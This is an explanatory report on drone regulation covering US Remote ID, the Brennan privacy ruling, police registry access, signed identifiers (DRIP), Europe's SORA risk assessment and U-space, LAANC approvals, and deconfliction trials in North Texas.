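The FAA assembled a group of prospective suppliers in early 2020 and learned of difficulties it admitted it had not foreseen. For example, the group would have had to write technical specifications for exchanging data with drones that nobody had yet designed. The FAA dropped the internet requirement and required only broadcasting, which it judged sufficient "for the time being" for the kinds of flight it then allowed. European regulators also required broadcasting and left network identification optional.

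The drone delivery company Wing had asked the FAA to restrict government access to past flight data and to limit how third parties could collect it. When the FAA announced its final decision, Wing objected that broadcast-only identification would be worse for its customers, because observers could follow a delivery and work out where people live and when they receive packages. The objection is fair, since Wing delivers to private homes. Working session IDs would only partly address it, as the drone's position would still be public. But a network would also have put privacy at risk. Anyone who got into its database could see months of flights, whereas a broadcast reveals only the current flight to people nearby.

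The change also made the rule much cheaper. The FAA estimated a net cost of $582 million over ten years for the proposal and $227 million for the final rule. The second figure includes only $3.6 million in savings, from shorter investigations. The FAA's case for the rule therefore depends on improvements in safety and security, which it did not value in dollars.

Manufacturers had until September 2022 to comply with the Remote ID rule, and operators had until September 2023. The FAA then gave manufacturers three months' leniency and operators six, conceding that many operators might find it "difficult or impossible" to comply in time. Full enforcement began in March 2024, nearly eight years after Congress asked for standards. In 2021 the agency had called Remote ID critical to allowing flight at night and over people, but that April it opened night flight to all certificated pilots, almost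 three years before operators faced penalties for flying without Remote ID.

### The privacy challenge

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned a drone shop, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the whole Remote ID rule. He argued that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant and so violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected his petition in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022).

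Because he challenged the rule as a whole, he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every application, and examples of possible abuse were not enough. Government monitoring counts as a search only if it intrudes on something that a person treats as private and that society accepts as private. Judge Pillard, who wrote the opinion, saw little privacy in flying a drone outdoors, where anyone can see it.

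Courts have sometimes found that tracking people in public is a search, and Brennan relied on two such cases. In one, the government had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, and in the other it had secretly followed a car by GPS for 28 days. Pillard gave three reasons why Remote ID was different:

- The rule requires owners to install equipment, which only creates the potential for surveillance. It does not direct the police to monitor anyone.
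- The broadcasts are brief and local. The FAA's survey found that recreational pilots fly about seven times a month, for 94 minutes in total, and Brennan himself put the signal's range at about one mile. The FAA had dropped the plan for suppliers to store flight data and said it had no plans to do so itself.
- The message contains no name, and the rule allowed only the FAA to match a serial number to its owner.

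Brennan also complained that the FAA had consulted companies privately, including the group advising it on internet reporting. The court found that these communications had not materially affected the rule.

The third reason is now much weaker. At the time, the FAA could disclose owners' details to the police only when this was relevant to the FAA's own enforcement. The agency widened its policy in September 2023, GAO reported in June 2024, and may now share the details with federal, state, tribal, local and foreign agencies investigating possible violations of any law they enforce. The court had said that such a change would require public notice, and it left room for challenges to particular uses of the data. The rule itself is probably still safe, because the other two reasons do not depend on who can search the registry. But someone the police had tracked for weeks through Remote ID would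 have a stronger case than Brennan, who could not point to any actual surveillance.

### From serial number to name

The broadcast gives the control station's location, so an officer with a phone and a suitable app may be able to walk straight to the pilot. If the pilot has left or is out of reach, the officer needs the FAA's registry to find the drone's owner.

When GAO investigated, officers who wanted information from the registry had to ask one of the FAA's 25 law enforcement liaison agents, who also dealt with matters such as drug smuggling. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this process said it would significantly delay their response. One large city's police had expected to search the registry themselves once operators had to comply with Remote ID. State, local and tribal agencies knew little about Remote ID. The FAA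 had produced guidance on how police could use their own drones, but none on how to use Remote ID in investigations. GAO's sample was small. GAO also started work more than a year before operators had to comply, so police knowledge may have improved since.

The delays continued after enforcement began. During the "mystery drone" sightings in the north-eastern United States in late 2024, local police still could not search the registry, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*.

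The FAA has since built a lookup tool called DiSCVR. *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight* (McNabb, 2026) describes it as connecting Remote ID broadcasts with registration and airspace authorisation records. The tool does not receive the broadcasts itself, so an officer must capture the serial number some other way and enter it, according to FAA guidance. Most police forces still go through an intermediary, either an FAA liaison agent or an intelligence-sharing centre that works with the Department of Homeland Security. Direct access requires sponsorship and approval from Homeland Security.

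GAO reports that the Department of Justice chose not to take part and had no direct access to the FAA's drone data. Homeland Security was developing an app to read Remote ID broadcasts and look up the drone's owner. It expected to finish by August 2025, but GAO still lists the recommendation to plan the app's release as open. The FAA did not demonstrate its own tool to local police at a national conference until March 2026, five years after it issued the rule. It had required operators to identify their drones well before most police could make full use of the information.

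### What pilots of crewed aircraft can detect

In 2021 the FAA said Remote ID would give other aircraft greater awareness of nearby drones. The D.C. Circuit went further, describing direct signalling between pilots as "a major planned use" of the rule. That use helped the government's privacy case because it does not require the authorities to read the broadcast. But FAA officials later told GAO that Remote ID was not designed to let crewed aircraft detect drones.

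A researcher who had tested the idea supported the officials' view, telling GAO that range varies greatly among beacons that meet the FAA's standards. A pilot could receive one beacon's signal from far enough away to avoid the drone, while another's reached only a fraction of that distance. A light aircraft at 120 miles per hour covers a mile in 30 seconds and a quarter of a mile in less than eight, so a weak beacon might give the pilot almost no time to react.

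Short range also limits what Remote ID can do for other drones. Commercial operators told GAO that flights beyond their sight require real-time data over a network like the one the FAA proposed in 2019. The FAA expected the industry to build such a network voluntarily while continuing to broadcast. An industry group said there was little willingness to build one, partly because of signal interference. In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that its coming rule on flight beyond visual line of sight would provide a way forward. A network might revive the privacy dispute, because the court had relied on the broadcast's short range and the lack of stored data.

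### Forged broadcasts and signed identifiers

Part 89 does not require Remote ID messages to include a cryptographic signature, so a receiver cannot tell whether a message came from the drone it describes. Anyone with a programmable Wi-Fi or Bluetooth transmitter can send a message in the correct format. Commenters warned the FAA in 2020 that attackers could make non-existent drones appear on people's screens. Impersonating a real drone may be a more serious problem. Each drone broadcasts its serial number, so someone nearby can copy it and use it on another drone. A police officer who looks up the number will find a properly registered owner, and may then blame that owner or dismiss a real threat.

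The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has designed a solution called the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP). RFC 9374, published in 2023, specifies an identifier that depends on a pair of cryptographic keys. The drone keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to produce one.

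The identifier has 128 bits, the same length and format as a modern internet address. Of these, 28 are a fixed prefix, 28 identify the authority and registry responsible for the drone, and 8 specify the cryptographic method. The remaining 64 are a hash, or short fingerprint, computed from the drone's public key and the other fields. An attacker can copy the identifier but cannot sign messages without the private key, and a different key would almost certainly produce a different hash.

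RFC 9434, also from 2023, describes the surrounding system. A registry signs a statement linking the drone's key to its identifier, and the drone broadcasts that statement along with signed position messages. A receiver that already holds the registry's public key can check both without an internet connection, which would be useful to an officer in a rural area. Anyone can see technical information such as the public key, but the registry releases the operator's personal details only to authorised people. DRIP thus preserves Part 89's separation between a public identifier and a private name.

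The existing broadcast format can carry a DRIP identifier in its session ID field, though the FAA had not yet made session IDs available in March 2025. RFC 9374 also shows how to write the identifier as a serial number. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, keeps lists of the session ID types and authentication methods accepted for the Remote ID standard, as described in its *Remote ID Number Registration*.

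Signing is of limited use while it is optional, because a receiver cannot safely ignore unsigned messages if most honest drones send them. A signature also proves only that the sender holds the key. A drone with a valid key can still report a false position if its owner has tampered with it or if someone is jamming or faking its GPS signal. Signed web requests, which some AI agents use to prove where they come from, have similar limits.

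### Compliant, careless and hostile operators

Remote ID helps compliant operators mainly by averting suspicion. The FAA says the main benefit of its lookup tool is ruling out drones that need no further investigation, so police can concentrate on the rest. In exchange, operators reveal their location to everyone in range.

Remote ID is probably most useful against careless operators, who buy ordinary drones, leave Remote ID on and fly where they should not. The D.C. Circuit's opinion cites a drone that flew over a Boston Red Sox game in 2019. Police said a juvenile was flying it. With Remote ID, an officer near the stadium could locate such a pilot during the flight and explain the rules or issue a penalty.

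Remote ID has to work on a large scale. During the 2023 season, the National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums, compared with about a dozen in 2017, according to CSIS. The increase shows that the restrictions alone did not keep drones away, but it is weak evidence about Remote ID because the season was over before the FAA's period of leniency ended in March 2024. Some of the increase may also reflect better detection equipment. A fairer test would compare how many intruding drones were broadcasting Remote ID in later seasons, and how many of their operators the police found.

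Hostile operators can switch the broadcast off, build a drone without it or copy someone else's number. The FAA's 2019 proposal cited a drone bomb that killed several people at a military parade in Yemen and an attempt to assassinate Venezuela's president. Such an attacker has no reason to broadcast a genuine identifier, and a fine would hardly deter them. Remote ID helps only indirectly, by making it easier to rule out lawful drones. Even then, a drone that isn't broadcasting may just be a toy below the weight limit or have a faulty transmitter.

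Stopping such a drone requires separate equipment and legal powers. Until recently, only a few federal agencies had the authority to jam, intercept or disable drones. In 2024, GAO also recommended that Congress amend the law on detecting them. The Safer Skies Act, part of the defence authorisation law for 2026, extended counter-drone powers to state and local authorities. Pearl and Badgi of CSIS consider it an open question whether those authorities can use the powers effectively. Officers will often have to decide within minutes whether to stop a drone, and they cannot rely on a registered serial number unless they are sure it belongs to the drone overhead.

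## Europe's risk categories for drone flights

Remote ID shows who is flying a drone, but a regulator also has to decide which flights to permit. The European Union put its main categories into a single regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), whereas the FAA worked from individual exceptions towards general rules. The EU regulation sorts drone flights by risk, and whether an operator needs permission depends on the category.

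### Open, specific and certified

- **Open category.** The operator needs no prior approval. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and keep a safe distance from people. It may not fly over dense crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. The pilot must keep it in sight, with exceptions for flights that use an observer and for drones that follow their pilot automatically.
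- **Specific category.** This covers flights that break any of those limits. The operator normally submits a risk assessment and obtains an authorisation from the aviation authority of the country where it is registered.
- **Certified category.** This includes carrying passengers, flying certified drones over crowds and carrying dangerous goods that could seriously harm bystanders in an accident. The drone and the operator need certificates, and the pilot may need a licence, much as in crewed aviation. An authority can also put a flight in this category if nothing short of certification would reduce its risk enough.

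The open category's weight and height limits are almost the same as those of Part 107 in the United States. None of the three categories depends on whether the operator is paid, so the EU avoided the division between businesses and hobbyists that led to litigation against the FAA. Model aircraft clubs can still obtain authorisations of their own.

The specific category is the broadest, and most of the difficult decisions fall in it. Operators must aim for safety equivalent to that of crewed aviation, but the regulation gives no formula for showing that they have reached it.

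### How SORA grades a flight

The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, developed it with help from companies including Wing, Amazon and the drone maker DJI. The current version, 2.5, appears in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted a modified version in September 2025.

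SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Its limit for collisions with crewed aircraft is one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart.

The ground target limits how often an operator can lose control of a drone. Suppose that one in 100 losses of control over a suburb killed someone. The operator could then lose control no more than once in 10,000 flight hours. Over a district ten times as densely populated, the limit would be about once in 100,000 hours. SORA replaces this calculation with ground risk classes, each representing roughly ten times the risk of the class below it.

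After describing the planned flight (step 1), the operator finds the ground risk class (step 2) from the drone's size and maximum speed and the highest population density below. The area includes a margin where the drone might fall after a loss of control. These are the classes for the three smallest size bands:

| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
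|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from people involved in the flight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Precautions can lower the class (step 3). It drops by one or two if buildings would shelter people from the drone, or if the drone flies when fewer people are about. It drops by one if the operator watches the ground during the flight. A parachute or another means of softening the impact can lower it by one or two. A flight that remains above class 7 is too risky for SORA.

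Steps 4 and 5 assess the risk of encountering crewed aircraft. The air risk class runs from ARC-a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to ARC-d, where encounters are most likely. The class depends on altitude, air traffic control, nearby airports and whether the area is urban. An operator can lower it by restricting when or where the drone flies. Keeping the drone in sight also lowers it by one class, though never to ARC-a. If the drone flies out of sight, the operator needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft (step 6), and the requirements become stricter from ARC-b to ARC-d. In ARC-b at low altitude, avoiding a collision may require little more than descending quickly.

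The two classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL (step 7):

| Air risk class | Ground risk 1 or 2 | Ground risk 3 | Ground risk 4 | Ground risk 5 | Ground risk 6 | Ground risk 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

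The operator then works out how reliably the drone must stay out of neighbouring areas (step 8) and how strictly to meet 17 safety objectives (step 9). The objectives cover matters such as crew training, maintenance and the radio link. The operator must show that it meets eight of them at a low level of robustness for SAIL I, rising to all 17 at a high level for SAIL VI. Finally, the operator assembles the evidence for the authority (step 10).

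A precaution's robustness depends on how much it reduces risk and how certain that reduction is, and the weaker of the two sets the level. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), a declaration is enough for low robustness. For medium robustness, the operator must also identify the supporting evidence, and for high robustness, the authority or a third party must check that evidence before the flight is approved. Design rules follow a similar pattern. Manufacturers mostly make declarations up to SAIL III, EASA verifies the design at SAIL IV, and SAIL V and VI require a type certificate, as for a crewed aircraft.

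As with the early US exemptions, an authority that accepts a declaration without checking it is trusting the operator's word. But SORA mostly limits this to lower-risk flights, and authorities may examine the evidence later.

### An inspection flight over a suburb

Suppose a company wants to inspect roofs in a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is one metre across, has a maximum speed of 25 metres per second and will fly out of the pilot's sight. The table gives a ground risk class of 5. If the airspace is ARC-b, the flight is SAIL IV, and EASA must verify the drone's design.

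The company can lower the ground risk class by one point for shelter, to 4, if the drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house and will not fly over large outdoor gatherings. This lowers the flight to SAIL III. Ten of the 17 objectives then become less demanding, and the number requiring high robustness falls from four to one. The manufacturer's declarations can largely replace EASA's verification.

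In ARC-c, the same point would make no difference, because ground risk classes 4 and 5 both give SAIL IV. The company could still reach SAIL III by keeping the drone in sight, which would lower the air risk to ARC-b.

The company must also consider where the drone might go if it flew away. Under SORA, the surrounding area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 km. This drone could fly 4.5 km in that time, so the minimum applies. At SAIL III, the least demanding containment requirements are enough if the surrounding area averages under 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor gathering of more than 40,000 people is within 1 km.

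Small differences in population data can therefore change a flight's risk category. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the aviation consultancy Egis, describes a complaint from the drone operator FlyingBasket that more detailed population maps can raise the SAIL unnecessarily. SORA uses the highest density below the flight, so a single apartment block that pushes one small map square above 5,000 people per square kilometre could raise the company's ground risk class to 6. The one-point reduction for shelter would only bring it back to 5, or SAIL IV. JARUS recommends map squares at least about 200 metres wide for flights up to 152 metres high, and smoothing more detailed maps. That advice should prevent the worst distortions if national authorities follow it.

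### Standard scenarios and self-approval

Some operators can avoid a separate assessment of each operation by flying under a standard scenario, a type of flight for which the regulation lists every required precaution. An operator that declares it will follow the list needs no authorisation. In one scenario, observers watch the sky so that the drone can fly farther from its pilot.

A light operator certificate, by contrast, depends on the organisation. If an operator has shown it can manage its own safety, a national authority can let it approve some of its own flights. For those flights, the operator needs neither an authorisation nor a declaration. EASA also accepts the certificate as meeting SORA's highest standard for operator competence.

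The certificate comes closer to staged permission than SORA does. SORA grades flights by risk, but an operator with enough evidence can apply for SAIL IV without first flying at lower levels. Data from earlier flights can support an application, though JARUS warns that the safety record of open-category drones does not automatically count in the specific category. EASA plans to collect statistics on authorisations, drone use and incidents, but the regulation does not widen the limits for all operators once enough flights have gone safely.

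### Slow and uneven approvals

Europe has a common method, but national authorities process the applications. Italy granted its first SAIL III authorisation in March 2026, for flights over urban areas near Rome's Fiumicino airport, according to Avion Tourism's *At Fiumicino airport the first SAIL III flight in Italy* (2026). Spain's first followed in July, when the regulation was about seven years old, and covered urban deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. The operator's announcement, sUAS News' *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain’s First SAIL III Authorization* (2026), describes nearly a year of work with the regulator and the drone's manufacturer. Later applicants may find the process easier, because the Spanish case was also an early use of new EASA guidance.

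The trade publication Autonomy Global reports that authorities are struggling to keep up with demand, and that a shortage of operational evidence now limits flights beyond visual line of sight more than the rules do. Egis' *U-space implementation in Europe* (2026) reports that the European Commission has also named authorisation delays and complex risk assessments among the obstacles to its drone strategy.

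EASA acknowledged that ambiguities in the previous version of SORA would lead countries to apply it differently. The agency clarified who must supply which evidence and allowed authorities to use outside bodies to review applications. For flights within the pilot's sight up to SAIL II, an authority may now check only the operator's table showing how it meets each requirement, without receiving the operations manual. These changes should free some of the authorities' staff to review riskier applications, but they help operators seeking SAIL III less.

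EASA concedes that countries do not yet agree on examples of airspace that qualifies as ARC-a. The roof inspection would be SAIL III under either ARC-a or ARC-b once the company has claimed the point for shelter, but only ARC-b requires a way to detect other aircraft. The same flight could therefore need more equipment in one country than in another.

EASA also removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements as disproportionate, though it still recommends a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III. Removing these requirements is the least convincing of the simplifications, because an attacker who takes over a drone can choose where it will do the most harm.

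### U-space: approval for each flight

SORA does not yet cover collisions between two drones. For areas where drone traffic may become dense, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) created U-space, airspace in which most drones may fly only with the support of four digital services:

- Network identification reports the drone's position, speed and course during the flight, along with its serial number, the operator's registration number and the pilot's location or take-off point.
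- Geo-awareness gives operators current information about airspace restrictions.
- Traffic information shows them nearby aircraft that announce themselves electronically.
- Flight authorisation approves each flight individually.

Network identification resembles the internet reporting that the FAA dropped from Remote ID. It is required in U-space but optional elsewhere in Europe. Aviation authorities, air traffic services and other U-space providers can receive the data, while the public may see only the data that the law treats as public.

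Before each flight, the operator sends its plan to a certified service provider. The provider accepts the plan if it does not overlap in space and time with a flight that already has authorisation, a check known as strategic deconfliction. Police, medical and other special flights have priority, and the rest are first come, first served. When the drone is ready to take off, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorisation. The provider can still change or withdraw it, for example if a crewed aircraft in an emergency needs the airspace.

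Operators need this approval in addition to any authorisation required in the specific category. The national authority decides whether the operator may carry out that kind of flight, and the provider decides whether a particular flight fits around the others. Egis notes that keeping crewed aircraft apart from drones in uncontrolled airspace depends on those aircraft being electronically visible to the U-space system.

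### One working U-space

As of May 2026, the only U-space in operation was at San Salvo in Italy. It opened on 1 January 2026. *European Network of U-space Stakeholders* (Suomi and Borgna, 2025) describes it as 307 square kilometres of uncontrolled airspace over a sparsely populated area, up to 120 metres high.

Italy's first U-space was planned around Amazon's drone deliveries, but Amazon withdrew a few days before the opening. Avion Tourism's *ENAC launches the first European U-Space* (2025) reports that Amazon also gave up its Italian light operator certificate. *Airspace World 2026* (Butterworth-Hayes, 2026), based on a talk by Alberto Iovino of D-Flight, the service provider, reports that eleven other drone companies joined, but they knew little about U-space and took longer than expected to prepare. It adds that the planned charges no longer worked because they had assumed very large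 numbers of deliveries.

Iovino also said that the system could not record whether an authorised flight had taken place, which is surprising since network identification is supposed to track each drone throughout its flight. This is a serious gap for a pioneering project, because nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how many flights there were.

Elsewhere, preparations are at different stages. Spain has passed a decree and chosen ENAIRE (2026), its air navigation provider, to supply shared airspace data once certified. Germany still had legal and organisational work to do in April 2026, according to DLR's *Advancing U-space in Germany* (2026). Unmanned Airspace reports that Helsinki and Vantaa are building the digital infrastructure first, hoping to attract operators, while Antwerp, Rotterdam, Hamburg and Liège are starting from existing demand, such as flights at ports and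 medical deliveries. Relying on demand from a single customer is risky, as San Salvo shows.

Becoming a U-space provider can be slow. ANRA Technologies was the first company EASA certified to provide U-space services across the EU, after an evaluation of almost two years, according to Warwick in *ANRA First Approved As EU-Wide U-Space Service Provider*. Air navigation providers are not allowed to fund U-space with the charges airlines pay them.

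Weak demand makes these costs harder to justify. ENAIRE recorded 7,570 drone operations requiring prior coordination in 2025, or about 21 a day across Spain. At that level, few flights are likely to compete for the same airspace. Skeyes, Belgium's air navigation provider, authorised 20,699 drone flights in the airspace it manages that year, 26% more than in 2024, according to its *Drones and U-space*. It used an existing application, before any Belgian U-space had opened. But official counts miss much of the traffic. Egis cites detection studies that often found about as many drone flights in a day as the authorities that approve specific-category flights reported in a month. Not all of the detected flights would need U-space services, so governments cannot easily tell where U-space would be worth the cost.

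## Automated flight approval and traffic coordination by private services

In U-space, a private provider approves each flight before take-off. The United States uses private software for similar work in two systems. One, the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), approves flights near airports. The other, which the FAA is still evaluating in North Texas, keeps competing companies' delivery drones apart.

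### LAANC: approval in seconds near airports

Part 107 requires an operator to get permission from air traffic control before flying in the controlled airspace around an airport. When the rule took effect in 2016, FAA staff handled every request by hand. Tens of thousands piled up, and the average wait reached 104 days, according to the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) Concept of Operations* (2020). The agency decided to supply maps and rules to private companies, which would build apps and deal with operators.

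Under LAANC, air traffic staff make most of the safety judgements before anyone asks to fly. Staff at each airport set a height ceiling, from zero to 400 feet, for every square on a map of the surrounding area. They consider approach and departure routes, helicopter traffic and other factors, as the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Facility Maps* explains.

An operator enters the area, height, date, start time and duration of a flight in an app. The app compares these with the map and with other airspace data, such as temporary flight restrictions. There are three possible results:

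- If the flight stays at or below the ceiling and breaks no other restriction, approval is automatic and almost immediate. The app's supplier sends the FAA a copy.
- If the flight would go above the ceiling but no higher than 400 feet, the request goes to the local air traffic manager. An answer may take hours or days, and a request still undecided 24 hours before the flight expires. Hobbyists cannot make these requests through LAANC.
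- If the area is closed to drones, the app rejects the request.

In one of the FAA's examples, an estate agent's photographer wants to fly four miles from San Francisco International Airport the next morning. The ceiling there is 100 feet, and the photographer agrees to stay below it, so an app approves the flight. The approval message requires the operator to be reachable by phone throughout the flight, and the FAA may cancel the permission at any time.

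In another example, a contractor wants to map a golf course about a mile from the airport at Easton, Maryland. The ceiling there is zero, so a person has to review the request, and denies it five days later. The contractor cannot negotiate but can submit a new request to fly within 10 feet of the ground, or the golf club could get its pictures from a cherry picker instead.

The FAA says automatic approval is "not a delegation of authority" to the companies. This is fair, because the app only looks up a limit that public employees have already set. Each company must also sign an agreement with the FAA and pass tests before offering the service. Controllers can see the approved flights on a map, with a phone number for each.

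LAANC clearly speeds up approval, but its effect on compliance is harder to judge. It works at the planning stage and does not track drones in flight. The FAA designed it for the "well informed/well intended operator", and the 2020 version did not check registration numbers against the agency's records. By making lawful flying easy, LAANC should reduce the temptation to fly without permission, but it cannot detect anyone who flies without using it.

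LAANC checks each request against airspace data but not against other drones' flight plans, so two operators can receive approval for the same square at the same time. This is tolerable when both can see their drones and steer clear of each other. Companies flying beyond visual line of sight need another way to keep their drones apart.

### How strategic deconfliction works

Under the FAA's uncrewed aircraft system traffic management (UTM), the agency sets the rules and operators coordinate their own flights through software services, without a central controller directing the drones. Operators may use different service suppliers, so the suppliers need a common way to exchange plans. In North Texas they use F3548-21, a technical standard from ASTM International.

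Under the standard, strategic deconfliction has five steps:

1. The operator chooses a route and time. Its supplier describes the flight as a series of volumes, each a block of airspace with a start time and an end time. The volumes are larger than the drone, to allow for wind and navigation errors.
2. The supplier asks a shared discovery service which other suppliers have plans nearby at about the same time. The discovery service is an index. It tells the supplier whom to ask, but does not hold the detailed plans.
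3. The supplier gets the details from the other suppliers and compares the volumes. Two flights conflict only if their volumes overlap in area, height and time.
4. If there is a conflict, the operator changes the route, height or time, and the supplier checks again.
5. The supplier registers the new plan with the discovery service, which accepts it only if the supplier has seen the latest version of every relevant plan. Otherwise two companies could check at the same moment, find the airspace empty and both claim it.

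Suppose that company A has already registered a delivery that crosses a park. Company B then plans a delivery across the same park.

| Flight over the park | Height | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 150 to 250 feet | 10:03 to 10:07 |
| Company B, first plan | 200 to 300 feet | 10:04 to 10:08 |
| Company B, leaving four minutes later | 200 to 300 feet | 10:08 to 10:12 |
| Company B, flying higher | 260 to 360 feet | 10:04 to 10:08 |

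B's first plan conflicts with A's between 200 and 250 feet from 10:04 to 10:07. Either change removes the overlap. If the two flights have equal priority, B has to change its plan because A registered first.

Suppose that B leaves later, but A's drone meets a headwind and is still over the park at 10:09. Both drones are in the same block of airspace, although their plans did not conflict. Conformance monitoring is meant to catch this. A's supplier compares the drone's reported position with its plan and, when the drone strays or runs late, marks the flight as "nonconforming" and alerts the other suppliers. If the operator cannot bring the drone back within its plan, the flight becomes "contingent". B can then hold its drone back or change course. If B had chosen to fly higher instead of leaving later, A's delay would not have put both drones in the same block.

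Large volumes make it easier for a drone to stay within its plan, but they also keep other companies out of more airspace. A company that books large volumes early could crowd out its rivals, so someone has to decide how large a volume may be and whose flights get priority. The FAA's *Operator Consortium Discussion* (2023) lists priority and conformance monitoring among the policy questions still open in November 2023.

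### Competing deliveries in North Texas

Before the evaluation, the FAA had run a field test of the standard's main functions. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* found that automated tests were effective for checking that suppliers' systems worked. It also found gaps in how the standard had been put into practice, including in the procedure for deciding when a supplier's system should count as offline and in checking over many flights how reliably drones stay within their planned volumes. Both gaps matter because the other companies depend on a supplier to answer their queries and to file plans that its drones can keep to.

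The North Texas evaluation moved the system into everyday commercial use. In 2024 the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same Dallas-area airspace without observers watching the drones. Dallas Innovates' *Drone History Made in North Texas with First FAA-Approved Commercial Flights* calls this a first in US aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA “authorises UTM-based multi-operator BVLOS flights in Dallas ahead of schedule”* reports that the flights took place in uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet, and quotes Joseph Rios of NASA explaining that a company could build the conflict-detection service for its own use, as Wing had.

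The FAA reviews each service before drones rely on it. Under its Near-Term Approval Process, a supplier signs an agreement with the agency and submits evidence that its service meets the relevant criteria. The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024) lets suppliers propose other criteria or other ways of meeting them. Approval gives an operator "safety credit" when applying for a waiver or exemption, according to Autonomy Global's *Approving UTM Services*. It is not a certificate, and the FAA still decides whether that operator may fly. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* reports that the agency has begun issuing letters of acceptance for strategic deconfliction and that the services are spreading to more locations.

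By January 2026, the evaluation included 17 service suppliers and operators. Unmanned Airspace reports that in January and February, Wing and another delivery company, Flytrex, made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie, near Dallas. Their systems exchanged plans and changed flight paths without the companies' staff having to contact each other.

Brandon Lint, who works on regulation at SkyGrid, a Boeing company that develops such services, says those flights had "zero airspace conflicts". This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the software may have removed many overlaps before take-off, or the two companies' flights may seldom have crossed. A more useful record would include the number of plans that overlapped, drones that strayed from their plans and drones that came too close to each other. Even if none of the 8,000 flights came too close to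 another, the true rate of such encounters could be as high as about one in 2,700 flights, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

GAO staff visited the site and watched companies collecting data there, and GAO's public account describes no collisions or failed deconfliction between participants. But it gives no rates for conflicts or straying drones. The lack of reported failures is also weaker evidence than it would be in an open trial, because the FAA asks participants, in *Listening Session Industry*, to coordinate with the evaluation team before making public statements.

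### Can the industry govern itself?

GAO reports that the FAA, in its 2025 proposal for a general BVLOS rule, concluded from the experience in North Texas that industry can "effectively self govern many aspects" of setting up and running a traffic management system. The FAA attributed this to the companies' commitment to follow a common standard.

The evidence shows only that delivery companies shared flight plans in a common format with competitors, and changed their own flights when necessary, while the FAA controlled their permission to fly and watched the results. Each company also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because a collision would damage its own drone and could set back approval for everyone. A company that refused to share its plans could not have taken part.

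North Texas offers much less evidence of how the industry would handle a participant that filed oversized volumes, hid failures or let its drones run late. Companies can write rules against such conduct, and their software can measure some of it, but they have a conflict of interest in expelling a competitor. A regulator is better placed to expel a participant, provided it can see the suppliers' data and has staff to examine it.

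### Part 146: certifying the services

The FAA's August 2025 proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, would regulate the flights under Part 108 and the services that support them under Part 146. Under Part 146, companies that offer strategic deconfliction and similar services would become certified "automated data service providers".

According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, the agency would approve and regulate the providers, whose services would have to undergo vetting and testing and meet industry standards. An operator could hire a provider or become one, but NBAA (2025), the business aviation association, notes that becoming one would require going through the same approval process. Large companies such as Wing could therefore keep the systems they have built, while smaller ones could buy a service instead of developing the software.

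The main change from the Near-Term Approval Process is that a certificate would have a permanent legal basis. At present, a supplier's approval is useful only when an operator cites it in an application for a waiver or exemption. The proposal would let operators flying under the general rule use certified services without justifying that choice each time.

Part 146 should also produce better evidence. Operators would have to report failures of automated data services, along with flight data, loss of control and unplanned landings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. The FAA could use the failure reports and flight data to calculate how often a service fails. This would help only if the agency analyses the reports, which it failed to do with those from early exemption holders.

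Companies that build traffic management systems welcomed the proposal and, according to Butterworth-Hayes in *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM*, particularly praised Part 146. Lint, who worked on both parts at the FAA before joining SkyGrid, argues that removing Part 146 would seriously weaken the BVLOS rule. He says operators would have to build their own services or do without certified data, and much of the money that companies and the government have spent on traffic management would be wasted. He also points out that Section 932 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires the agency to set up a method for approving outside service providers, so the FAA would need another method if it dropped Part 146.

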